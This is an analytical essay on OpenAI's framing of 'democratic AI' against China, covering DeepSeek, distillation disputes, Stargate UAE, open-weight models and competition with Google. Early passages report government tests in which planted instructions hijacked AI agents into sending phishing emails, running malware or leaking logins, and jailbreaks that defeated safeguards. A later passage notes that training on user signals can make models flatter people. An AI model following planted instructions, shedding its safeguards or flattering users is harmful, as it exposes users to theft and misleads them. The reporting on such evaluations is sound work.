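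CAISI did find that DeepSeek's models were much easier for outsiders to misuse. It built agents, programs that let a model carry out tasks with tools such as email, and planted malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on leading American models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details in the simulation. Running the weights privately therefore does not make data safe if the model can also send email, though the likely thief in that case is whoever planted the instructions, who could be anyone.

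The charge about harmful answers held up well, at least in part. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Anthropic's earlier tests with questions about biological weapons also supported the charge. The 94 percent figure measures how easily someone can defeat the safeguards, which is slightly different from Lehane's claim that the models "more willingly" help. The evaluators also worked for a government that wanted American AI to win, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates", but a gap that large is hard to explain by bias.

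Lehane's explanation of this weakness is much less convincing. He said it reflected how the CCP regards American intellectual property. The Chinese government has no obvious reason to want a chatbot that teaches identity fraud, which people can commit in China too. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek, which had about 130 employees at the time, put less work into safeguards than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

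### What the proposed ban covered

TechRadar wrote that OpenAI wanted the government to ban DeepSeek for governments, militaries and intelligence services. The Internet Governance Project came closer when it described a ban on Chinese models in all Tier I countries, but OpenAI's proposal is narrower than either account.

It appears on page 8 of the submission, in a list of security requirements for data centres in Tier I, the group of allies and other favoured countries. The list is meant to protect the American technology those data centres use. One item would ban Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and Chinese-made "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". Lehane introduced the list with the words "could include", and he did not mention DeepSeek in it. The item before the ban on Chinese-made products would bar data centres from relationships with the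 military and intelligence services of China and its allies, which may be where the idea of a military ban came from.

It is unclear how many models he meant. The words about privacy and security may apply to all Chinese models or only to those that pose such risks. A ban on only the risky models might spare a copy of R1 on an American server, because it sends no user data to China. A ban on all of them would force American cloud providers to stop offering Chinese models, and many businesses would lose access to them. That would significantly weaken DeepSeek's influence abroad, so the headlines were partly right about the stakes.

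On either reading, Lehane's privacy argument is a weak justification for the proposal. DeepSeek's app is the main danger to users' data, but a rule for data centres in friendly countries would not affect the app if it ran on servers in China. The rule also would not stop anyone from running the model on a laptop. It would mainly restrict the use of Chinese models on servers that American or allied companies control, where users' data is safer. The proposal makes more sense as a precaution against insecure models inside important data centres, or as a way to keep customers on American products.

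The House committee recommended a more ordinary restriction in April 2025, that federal agencies should not buy or use Chinese AI models.

### The distillation dispute, 2025–2026

Lehane left distillation out of his charges against DeepSeek, but OpenAI still raised it with the House committee. An OpenAI executive, whom the committee did not name, wrote for its report that DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards in OpenAI's models "to extract reasoning outputs". These are the steps a reasoning model writes out to reach an answer, and a competitor that collects enough of them can train its own model to imitate the reasoning as well as the conclusions. Other industry figures told the committee that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and foreign bank accounts to buy dozens of accounts with American AI companies.

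The committee then announced that DeepSeek had trained its model on material "unlawfully obtained" from American models. Much of this finding came from OpenAI's own testimony, so it is not fully independent confirmation of what OpenAI had alleged in January. The testimony deserves weight because OpenAI is well placed to know who uses its systems, but OpenAI is also the injured party, and outsiders cannot check its logs.

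On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a longer memo with more specific accusations than before. Taipei Times (2026) quotes its complaint about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American frontier labs. According to The News, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and wrote that the employees had developed code to collect outputs automatically. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged the use of unauthorised resellers. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately reply to Reuters. The memo's title, which Mahmood gives in a footnote, refers to "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI was presenting its complaint that a competitor had copied its product as part of the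 contest between political systems.

By April 2026, Anthropic had also published a report on large distillation campaigns that it attributed to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, and Google had described similar campaigns. Reports from OpenAI and two competitors with separate systems make the basic allegation considerably more believable, although all three companies would benefit from action against Chinese labs.

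CyberScoop notes some irony in OpenAI's complaint about distillation, since writers and publishers were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission. OpenAI can reply that distillation breaks the terms its customers accept, while training on public text is fair use. That position is legally coherent but awkward, because OpenAI defended its own training by arguing that models learn patterns from works and do not copy them, and a distilled model does much the same with another model's answers.

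The more important question for the race is how much of DeepSeek's success came from distillation. Two witnesses disagreed about this at the House committee's hearing of 16 April 2026. Mahmood said that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1", and pointed to a paper in which the company described using external data to improve it. Chan considered the distillation campaigns serious and wanted to prevent them, but said they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs had published real innovations which American researchers recognise. One of his examples was DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computing and memory a model needs.

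Chan's view is more plausible, partly because he claims less. He accepts that distillation happened and denies only that it is the full explanation. "External data" is also a broad term, and DeepSeek's use of it does not show how much came from OpenAI or how much it helped.

CAISI's test of V4 in the spring of 2026 partly supports both sides. V4 looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's, which included private tests. It scored 96 or 97 percent on three sets of maths contest problems, almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test of translating software from one programming language to another. Kratsios, the director of OSTP, warned in a memo that April, summarised by ASIS International, that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem comparable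 on selected benchmarks for a fraction of the cost. V4's results fit this description, but DeepSeek could also have produced them by simply preparing the model for well-known tests. V4 was also cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas CAISI had found the year before that DeepSeek's models cost more. Chan's point about efficiency may explain this change better than copying does.

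The more DeepSeek relied on distillation, the weaker it is as evidence that China could reach AGI first. A lab that learns mainly from American models can stay close behind them but will have trouble passing them without ideas of its own. Lehane cited R1 as proof that the American lead was narrow and narrowing. If R1 was largely a copy, the lead could still narrow, but the natural remedy would be for American labs to guard their outputs better, which has little to do with copyright law or state AI bills.

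By July 2026 the Trump administration had accused another Chinese company, Moonshot, of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). At the same time the administration backed open-weight models, and Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, while covert, industrial-scale distillation is theft. Officials can apply that test to a Chinese company whether or not the state controls it.

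## Democratic AI abroad: government partnerships and open models

On 7 May 2025, eight weeks after Lehane's submission to OSTP, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for foreign governments that wanted to build on "democratic AI rails". Until then, the company had used the word "democratic" mainly in requests to the US government. The programme required it to choose partners and sign contracts, and those choices are better evidence of what it meant by "democratic" than its own definitions.

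### What a partner government gets and what it pays

OpenAI offered to help a partner country build data centres within its borders and to give its citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. OpenAI and the country would also jointly finance a fund for local start-ups. In return, the country would invest in expanding Stargate, "and thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI wanted ten such projects in the first phase.

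OpenAI did not specify in its launch post where the partner's Stargate money would go, but in a security paper ten days later it wrote that partners commit to expanding Stargate "here in the U.S." So a country pays for its own data centre and also invests in American ones, presumably hoping for a return on both. Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, asked whether countries could afford this. The price favours rich governments over poor ones, whether or not they are democratic.

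OpenAI repeated its three principles of democratic AI in slightly different words. It did not require partners to hold elections or list any other conditions on how they govern. It called respect for democratic processes and human rights critical, but in a passage about its own safety work.

In Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), Lehane said there was limited time to act because "the world's going to have to choose between democratic AI and autocratic [AI]". Altman was due to testify the next day at a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI race".

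In *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), written for Europeans, OpenAI compared AI with the "financial rails" that America and Europe had built for the world, and credited those rails with spreading democratic values. But Gulf monarchies have used the same financial system for decades and remain monarchies. The system has given Washington leverage, because it can cut a foreign bank off from dollars. The word "rails" also suggests infrastructure that is hard to leave once a country has built on it, and American AI infrastructure may well give Washington similar leverage. That would be valuable to the United States, but it wouldn't make any government more democratic.

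### The data centre in Abu Dhabi

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven hereditary monarchies with no political parties. On 15 May 2025, Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest outside the United States. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave the terms of its part in the project:

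- The first gigawatt would be a cluster called Stargate UAE, with 200 megawatts expected to go live in 2026.
- The UAE would also invest in American Stargate sites. It had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.
- The UAE would become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". It is unclear what this added, since people there could already use ChatGPT.

The Emirati company G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi’s Stargate UAE project*. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies the security and connections, and SoftBank is also a partner. OpenAI wrote that the site could serve up to half the world's population within 2,000 miles. That estimate looks high, because a circle of that size includes most of India and the Middle East but excludes eastern China, Southeast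 Asia and most of Europe.

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cost of the first phase at $30 billion. By then Iran had attacked Gulf states that host American forces, damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters the Emiratis were revising the plan, probably by spreading the later phases across the country and putting some facilities underground. The first phase was to go ahead with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

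### G42 and its Chinese ties

American officials had worried about G42 before. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting the company because of its links to Chinese firms such as Huawei. G42 denied working with the Chinese government and had already said it was phasing out Chinese hardware. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. GZERO Media reported that the Biden administration had brokered the deal to keep Beijing out.

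The deal over the campus followed the same logic. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in exchange for access to Nvidia chips and other American technology. Lehane could fairly count that concession as a gain in the contest with China.

G42 became acceptable by changing its suppliers and investors between Gallagher's letter and the launch of Stargate UAE, while the UAE's system of government stayed the same. Lehane had called DeepSeek "state-controlled", but that label fits G42 much better. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser, and he also leads the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund.

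### How OpenAI justified the label

In its announcement, OpenAI described its programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships" and said it hoped to build a "democratically powered AI network", but it did not claim that the UAE is a democracy. It referred to the UAE only indirectly, as one of the allies the programme helps, and gave no separate argument for starting with a monarchy.

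The argument has to be inferred from what OpenAI wrote about the programme as a whole. Countries want AI infrastructure and will get it from somebody, and if America doesn't supply it, they will get an authoritarian version of AI "that would deploy it to consolidate power". By that reasoning, even an undemocratic country does less harm on American technology, and the democratic world is stronger for having it as a customer.

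The argument's weak point is that the technology's origin doesn't determine what a government does with it. An Emirati official can try to consolidate power with either an American or a Chinese model. If the model is OpenAI's, whether the official succeeds depends on what the model will help with, how much of its use OpenAI can see, and whether OpenAI would act on what it sees.

### The principle about controlling citizens

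OpenAI's third principle is to prevent governments from using AI to amass power and to control their citizens. The Emirati government has a poor record on this. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American officials believed the government was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on users. The app's makers denied this.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) forbids persecution, mass surveillance and the erosion of "participation in civic processes" in every deployment, including those for partner governments. In a statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it designs its models not to facilitate "mass domestic surveillance". Because OpenAI helps operate the Abu Dhabi cluster, it is better placed to enforce such rules than a company that only sells chips.

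Speech is a harder issue. On the day OpenAI published those limits, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the two companies were building a version for the Emirati government that might restrict content. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line, but the details were not settled. The public would keep the global version, with changes where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

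OpenAI promised that localisation could change a model's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". It also promised to tell users whenever it left something out for legal reasons, and why. Both promises are worthwhile, and it is better to disclose censorship than to hide it. But OpenAI listed them among its commitments for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. They may not cover a version that it builds with G42 for officials, in which case only the broader limits would certainly apply.

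Those limits also conflict with OpenAI's promise to respect local laws, and OpenAI did not explain which commitment takes precedence. Where the law restricts political speech, a model that complies with it helps, in a small way, to keep citizens out of politics.

OpenAI advertises local data centres as a way to support "the sovereignty of a country's data", meaning that the data stay in the country and under its control. In Estonia, where OpenAI is piloting a localised ChatGPT for students, people can reasonably see local storage as protection. In the UAE, it puts users' questions within reach of a government they cannot vote out, which for an Emirati dissident is much like the risk that Lehane saw in DeepSeek's app.

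Nobody has shown that the Emirati government has used OpenAI's models to control its citizens. The best-documented uses are routine. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026), Altman was in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026 for the signing of four agreements. In one pilot, models help officials check food import permits against the rules. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. Many democracies would like such a system, but how liberal it is depends on the rules officials give it.

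OpenAI also has a financial reason not to scrutinize how the Emirati government uses its models. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor that helped fund Stargate, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If an Emirati agency misused a model, OpenAI would have to decide whether to cut off a customer while relying on the country's ruling family for capital.

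### Three meanings of "democratic"

OpenAI's texts use "democratic" in at least three senses. It can describe how a country is governed, how a model behaves, or whose technology a country depends on. The distinction matters little in a case like Estonia's, where the three largely coincide, but it matters in the UAE, which is adopting OpenAI's technology and is not a democracy.

| What "democratic" describes | What one would check | Stargate UAE |
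|---|---|---|
| How a country is governed | Whether citizens can remove their rulers | No |
| How a model behaves | Whether it gives balanced answers and refuses to help with repression | Probably yes for the global ChatGPT, less clear for the government's version |
| Whose technology a country depends on | Whether the chips, models and operators come from America or its allies | Yes, apart from the local builder |

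The last meaning fits OpenAI's practice best. It explains why G42 became an acceptable partner when it dropped its Chinese ties, and why partners must invest in Stargate but need not hold elections. OpenAI comes close to stating this meaning in its security paper, whose three guiding principles are to build a coalition that promotes "U.S.-built democratic AI", to extend America's technological lead, and to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America. The measures that follow are meant to protect OpenAI's models from theft and unsafe deployment, and none of them protects a partner's citizens from their government.

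The model's behaviour also matters, and it gives the label "democratic" some meaning. OpenAI's published limits would have some value for an Emirati user if the company enforced them, and Chinese models have a documented tendency to repeat the CCP's line. But a model's behaviour is only a reason to call the model itself democratic, and it doesn't justify applying the label to the network of governments that buy it.

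In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) listed "Democratization" first among its principles and explained it as resisting AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". The founders had a similar worry in 2017. Stargate UAE does badly by that standard, because one man is in charge of the project's local partner, the country's security policy and the country's biggest wealth fund.

### The critics and the Chinese alternative

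An essay in Tech Policy Press describes OpenAI as wrapping itself in the American flag, and local data centres as a way to lock in relationships with foreign governments. According to the essay, the main danger to American AI companies is that models become interchangeable, as DeepSeek's success suggested they might. Customers who can easily switch models will look for the cheapest one, but switching is much harder for a customer that has spent billions on a data centre OpenAI operates. This explains the programme without reference to democracy, though a company can want loyal customers and also believe its product is better for them.

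Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), makes a broader criticism by comparing companies like OpenAI to colonial empires, which take land, labour and other resources and defend this by pointing to a worse empire that would otherwise win. The comparison is strained when applied to the UAE, because partner governments sign up voluntarily and often eagerly. It fits better for people who had no part in the agreement, which in a monarchy means nearly everyone.

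OpenAI replies to such criticism that the realistic alternative is Chinese technology. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because refusing the partnership would not have made the UAE a democracy. G42 had worked with Chinese partners before and could have returned to them. A data centre run by OpenAI is also easier to inspect than one run by Huawei, and its supply of new chips is easier to cut off.

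The strength of this justification depends on what China could have offered. China was short of advanced chips for its own labs, so it probably could not have supplied a comparable one-gigawatt cluster in 2025. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* lists what the UAE had to offer in return, including abundant energy and rapid construction, which American companies badly wanted, so both sides needed the deal. But if the Chinese alternative was weak, Washington and OpenAI had room to ask for more, such as independent audits of how the UAE government uses the models. The published terms include promises about China and investment but no requirement of that kind.

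Even if the reply is right, it shows only that the project is better than a Chinese one, not that it is democratic. OpenAI could have called the programme "American AI" and defended it on the same grounds. That would have been more accurate, though harder to sell to countries wary of depending on the United States.

### gpt-oss and the free American model

Besides selling infrastructure, OpenAI competed with Chinese AI abroad by giving models away. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two language models with open weights, its first such release since GPT-2 in 2019 (Yang, 2025, *American AI Companies Open Up To Counter China*). DeepSeek's free model, R1, had put pressure on the company. In January, days after R1 came out, Altman had admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source.

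Altman presented gpt-oss as part of the same contest, saying he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". Here "democratic" can reliably describe only the model's American origin. As before, it can hardly describe the users, because anyone can download the weights, including developers in China, whom OpenAI had cut off from its paid service a year earlier. It cannot reliably describe the model's behavior either, because people who have the weights can retrain it and remove its safeguards, and OpenAI cannot see what they do with it or take it back.

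Free weights also weaken OpenAI's effort to get other countries to build on "democratic AI rails". A government that runs gpt-oss on its own computers can keep using it without OpenAI's permission, so neither OpenAI nor Washington gains much leverage. The models might still spread American technical habits and defaults, and they give developers who want a free model an alternative to a Chinese one. That is a reasonable goal, but a more modest one than building a network of countries tied to Stargate.

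### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched frontier models. A country could now run a leading Chinese model in a data centre that used American chips, a combination that does not fit the choice Lehane described between democratic and autocratic AI.

Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI боїться китайських ШІ моделей з відкритою вагою*, reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that the US government should look for ways to create regulatory fear and doubt about the new models, because open weights were bound to hold back the frontier labs' capital spending. He soon withdrew this argument, which would have applied equally to an open-weight model from France because it was about investment. Brockman was more relaxed. He called K3 "pretty good" and thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had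 distilled it from OpenAI's models, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

Meanwhile reports spread that the Trump administration was considering a ban on advanced Chinese models. On 24 July Nvidia, Meta and others defended open weights in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Its argument was also patriotic, since it credited open-source software with giving generations of American engineers a shared foundation. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads it as an attempt to head off government limits on open models. Constantin (2026) noted that day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI was not among the first 25 signatories. OpenAI had signed by the next day, without much publicity, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs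 letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Fortune (2026) asked whether the leading AI companies' support for keeping Chinese models available was genuine. A day's delay is weak evidence about OpenAI's sincerity, but OpenAI was not leading the campaign.

Axios described Altman as "trying to occupy both sides". OpenAI sold closed models but backed investment in open ones. Altman also said its researchers had helped shape the petition for tools to slow AI down, and he had reportedly discussed such tools with the White House. He wanted government, not any one company, to make the decision to slow down through democratic processes.

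These positions are compatible as long as the open models are well behind the frontier. If they are close to it, restrictions that slow American labs would not stop people from using or improving weights that are already public, and would not apply to Moonshot. Altman's plan would then need China's agreement, which he had hoped for in May 2024 but left out of the two futures he described that July.

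In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weights models. He wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than America's, whether or not that government published the weights. He was at least as worried about China as Altman was, but he did not think banning China's free models would help.

By October OpenAI was directly urging businesses to consider where their AI models came from. At a summit in Dublin, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, advised companies to use "more Western models on the cyber front", as quoted in Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026). The Chinese state-owned newspaper also quoted an unnamed expert, who replied that a model's security depends on how people deploy it, not on where its developers live. The expert is right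 that deployment matters, but models also differ in security, as the American government's tests of DeepSeek showed, though a later Chinese model could still pass those tests.

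## Google as a rival after the turn to China

On 22 April 2025, forty days after Lehane warned the White House about the PRC, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told a federal court in Washington about OpenAI's difficulties with Google. He was a witness for the Justice Department in its case over Google's search monopoly. OpenAI took similar worries to the European Commission that September, and in December Altman told staff to put other work aside because of a new Google model. Google was still a rival, but OpenAI's requests to OSTP in the same months were about China.

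### Turley's testimony in the search case

Judge Amit Mehta had found in 2024 that Google monopolised the search market. The hearing in April was to decide what Google would have to change. The Justice Department wanted it to sell its Chrome browser and share search data with competitors. Asked whether OpenAI would try to buy Chrome, Turley answered, "Yes, we would, as would many other parties," as quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI would buy Google’s Chrome browser, ChatGPT chief says* (2025).

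Turley's complaint about search results was more substantial. ChatGPT relies on outside search engines such as Microsoft's Bing for up-to-date information, and OpenAI was having trouble with one supplier, which Turley did not name. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search technology in July 2024, and Google refused in August. OpenAI had told Google in an email that access "would enable us to provide a better product to users" (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Turley thought Google had no incentive to help a competitor, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). He also testified that Google's index of web pages and its records of what people search for would help OpenAI more quickly build a product that could compete directly with Google search (Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025)).

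OpenAI also worried about how people would find ChatGPT. Speaking for the company in a deposition, Turley said it had been "existentially worried" about "being locked out of Google, being locked out of Apple". He gave this as the reason for its deal with Apple, which let people reach ChatGPT through Siri.

Some evidence in the Justice Department's filing supports this fear. In January 2025 Google began paying Samsung under a three-year agreement to preinstall Google's Gemini chatbot. Motorola had planned to put Microsoft's Copilot on a phone but cancelled after Google made a "significant financial offer". Google's contracts with some phone companies also restricted rival assistants, and Google waived those terms only in the week before the trial.

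The filing is one side's argument, and its clearest examples are about Microsoft's product. ChatGPT did very well without being preinstalled. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* that it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store in 2025. Being shut out of Android phones was a handicap, but "existentially" now looks too strong. When Google's lawyer confronted Turley with an internal OpenAI document, Turley replied that it was meant to inspire employees and that OpenAI would still benefit from distribution partnerships.

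On 2 September 2025 Mehta declined to order a sale of Chrome. He did require Google to give "Qualified Competitors" some of its index and user data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. OpenAI's success probably weakened the case for drastic remedies. Tech Policy Press points out that Mehta's 286-page decision of 2024 mentioned ChatGPT twice and OpenAI not at all, but a year later he wrote that AI tools "may yet prove to be game changers" in competition with Google.

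### The meeting with the European Commission

On 24 September, three weeks after that ruling, OpenAI met with the office of Teresa Ribera, the European Union's competition chief. Notes of the meeting, reported on 9 October in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025), record "difficulties" in "competing with entrenched companies". OpenAI asked regulators to "avoid the lock-in of customers by large platforms" and said that access to key data was essential.

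OpenAI raised its concerns in a conversation with EU officials, and nobody has reported a formal complaint. Bloomberg lists Microsoft and Apple alongside Google among the companies concerned. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside backer and Apple distributed ChatGPT, so OpenAI was willing to raise concerns about its own partners. Google was still the main example. Reuters' *OpenAI flags competition concerns to EU regulators* (2025) includes the company's reply that it had only repeated what it said publicly about competition, particularly in relation to the antitrust investigations into Google.

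### What Altman told his staff

The public knows the text of Altman's two memos about Google only from press reports. The first dates from October 2025. In it he told colleagues that Google's recent progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". Palazzolo (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Warns of ‘Headwinds’ From Resurgent Google*, broke the story on 20 November, and OpenAI declined to comment. (Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, puts this memo in late November, which cannot be right if Palazzolo had already reported it.)

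OpenAI's researchers had heard that Google had a new model, later released as Gemini 3, developed with methods that seemed to have overtaken OpenAI's. Google credited part of the improvement to pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. Many people in the industry had thought there was little left to gain from pre-training. Kahn and colleagues mention rumours that several of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 had produced nothing better than its earlier models.

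Altman's answer in October was to look further ahead. According to The Decoder, he wanted "very ambitious bets", including work on automating AI research. He gave nearly opposite instructions on 1 December, two weeks after Gemini 3 came out. He declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, as people familiar with the memo told Bloomberg for *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The press reports describe these orders:

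- Make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions.
- Delay advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.
- Move people temporarily to ChatGPT and hold daily calls for those responsible for improving it (Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat*).
- Pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

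Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, describe this as putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of long-range projects such as AGI. That may oversimplify, because better models serve both purposes and the pause was temporary. But if they are right, competition with Google was pulling OpenAI away from AGI, the same goal that had made OpenAI's founders fear Google.

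The rivalry with Google may also have made OpenAI's models less safe. Altman reportedly wanted to make "better use of user signals", which means training models on what users respond to. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* warns that this can make a model flatter people.

OpenAI executives soon spoke publicly about the code red. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a conference on 9 December that it would help the company "focus" (Fortune, 2025). At the launch of GPT-5.2 that month, Fidji Simo, who runs the applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for months. She said the timing of its release was not directly related to the code red, though the extra resources had helped.

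### DeepSeek got a code red too

On 16 December Altman gave an interview to the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published it two days later as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz 2025). Altman said code reds were "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent things to do" and that OpenAI had declared one over DeepSeek earlier in the year. He said Google's Gemini 3 had so far had less impact than the company feared, but that it had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products "in the same way that DeepSeek did". Kahn and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude had also prompted an earlier code red.

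OpenAI's internal response to DeepSeek is the best evidence of how its managers handled a Chinese competitor when they were not writing to the government. In March Lehane presented DeepSeek as an arm of a hostile state. Inside the company, DeepSeek prompted a code red, as two American competitors also did, and Altman drew a lesson about products from it. OpenAI could still have believed that DeepSeek was dangerous in other ways, since a code red is meant to improve products and would be a strange response to espionage or sabotage.

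### Market share, money and computing power

In the same interview, Altman called Google "still a huge threat" and an "extremely powerful company", words that PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'* also quotes. He thought Google could have "smashed" OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, but he expected ChatGPT's lead over other chatbots to grow. He had written to his staff, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," but he had reason to sound calm in public because, by Goldman's account, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion.

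The figures support some of his confidence. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users a week, while Google reported 650 million a month for the Gemini app. Google's figure included people who opened the app only once a month, so the gap in weekly users was more than 150 million. In November, ChatGPT's website had more than four times as many visits as Gemini's, though Gemini's were growing and ChatGPT's had fallen since October.

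OpenAI was weaker among business customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated OpenAI's share of that market at 27 percent, compared with 40 percent for Anthropic and 21 percent for Google. OpenAI disputed the figures, noting that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. It said it had more than a million business customers, though that count does not measure market share.

The widest gap between Google and OpenAI was in money. Google had generated more than $70 billion in free cash flow over four quarters. OpenAI expected about $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and had projected that it would burn more than $100 billion in the coming years, according to Palazzolo. It was also renting servers from Google. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) called Gemini the "real threat" to OpenAI because Google had the money, data and chips to compete on a different level.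 Karpathy had made a similar point about DeepMind in 2018.

Altman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI planned to make the best models, build the best products around them and have enough infrastructure to serve them. OpenAI therefore wanted data centres to help it keep customers, as well as to stay ahead of China, the reason it had given the White House.

### The same months, side by side

| Date in 2025 | Audience | Main rival | What the rival had |
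|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | White House | PRC | State support and free use of copyrighted data |
| 22 April | Federal court | Google | Search data and control of distribution |
| 24 September | European Commission | Google and other large platforms | Data and locked-in customers |
| October | OpenAI staff | Google | A better way of developing models |
| 27 October | White House | PRC | Far more new power capacity |
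| 1 December | OpenAI staff | Google | Gemini 3 |

OpenAI still talked about Google in Washington, where Turley testified in court for the federal government in a case about Google. But he was answering lawyers' questions, while Lehane could choose what to ask OSTP for. None of Lehane's five requests in March dealt with Google's hold on search or phones, even though OpenAI had been trying to get Google's search results the summer before. He came closest to raising the subject in October, when he proposed secure data centres outside the constraints of the largest cloud companies, which include Google.

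In March, Lehane worried that Chinese developers had copyrighted works that American companies could not use. In April, Turley worried that Google had search records it would not share. Lehane's argument treats American companies as one side with a common interest, but in court OpenAI was asking for help against one of those companies.

The argument about China can also hurt OpenAI's case against Google. If America needs its strongest AI companies to beat China, weakening Google looks unwise. The Justice Department evidently expected this objection, because its filing includes a section about the sale of Chrome headed "No National Security Concerns". OpenAI could reply that competition at home makes American companies better. It praises "free and fair competition" in its first principle of democratic AI, but Lehane did not use that principle to ask for action against any dominant American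 company.

### From AGI dictatorship to a lost customer

OpenAI's founders had feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, which would have harmed everyone, including people who never used a Google product. In 2025 the concern was that OpenAI might lose users and revenue, and that customers would have less choice. Altman and his co-authors had used "existential" in 2023 to describe threats to humanity's survival, whereas Turley was "existentially" worried about a phone company installing another company's chatbot.

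The forum explains part of this, since a competition lawyer has little use for a witness's views on AGI, and a regulator can act on contracts and data but not on a philosophy of "one mind to rule the world". In the interview with Kantrowitz, which had no such limits, Altman said he wanted to "win in our space" and expected many other companies to do well too, adding, "I'm happy for them." He probably would not have written that about DeepMind in 2015.

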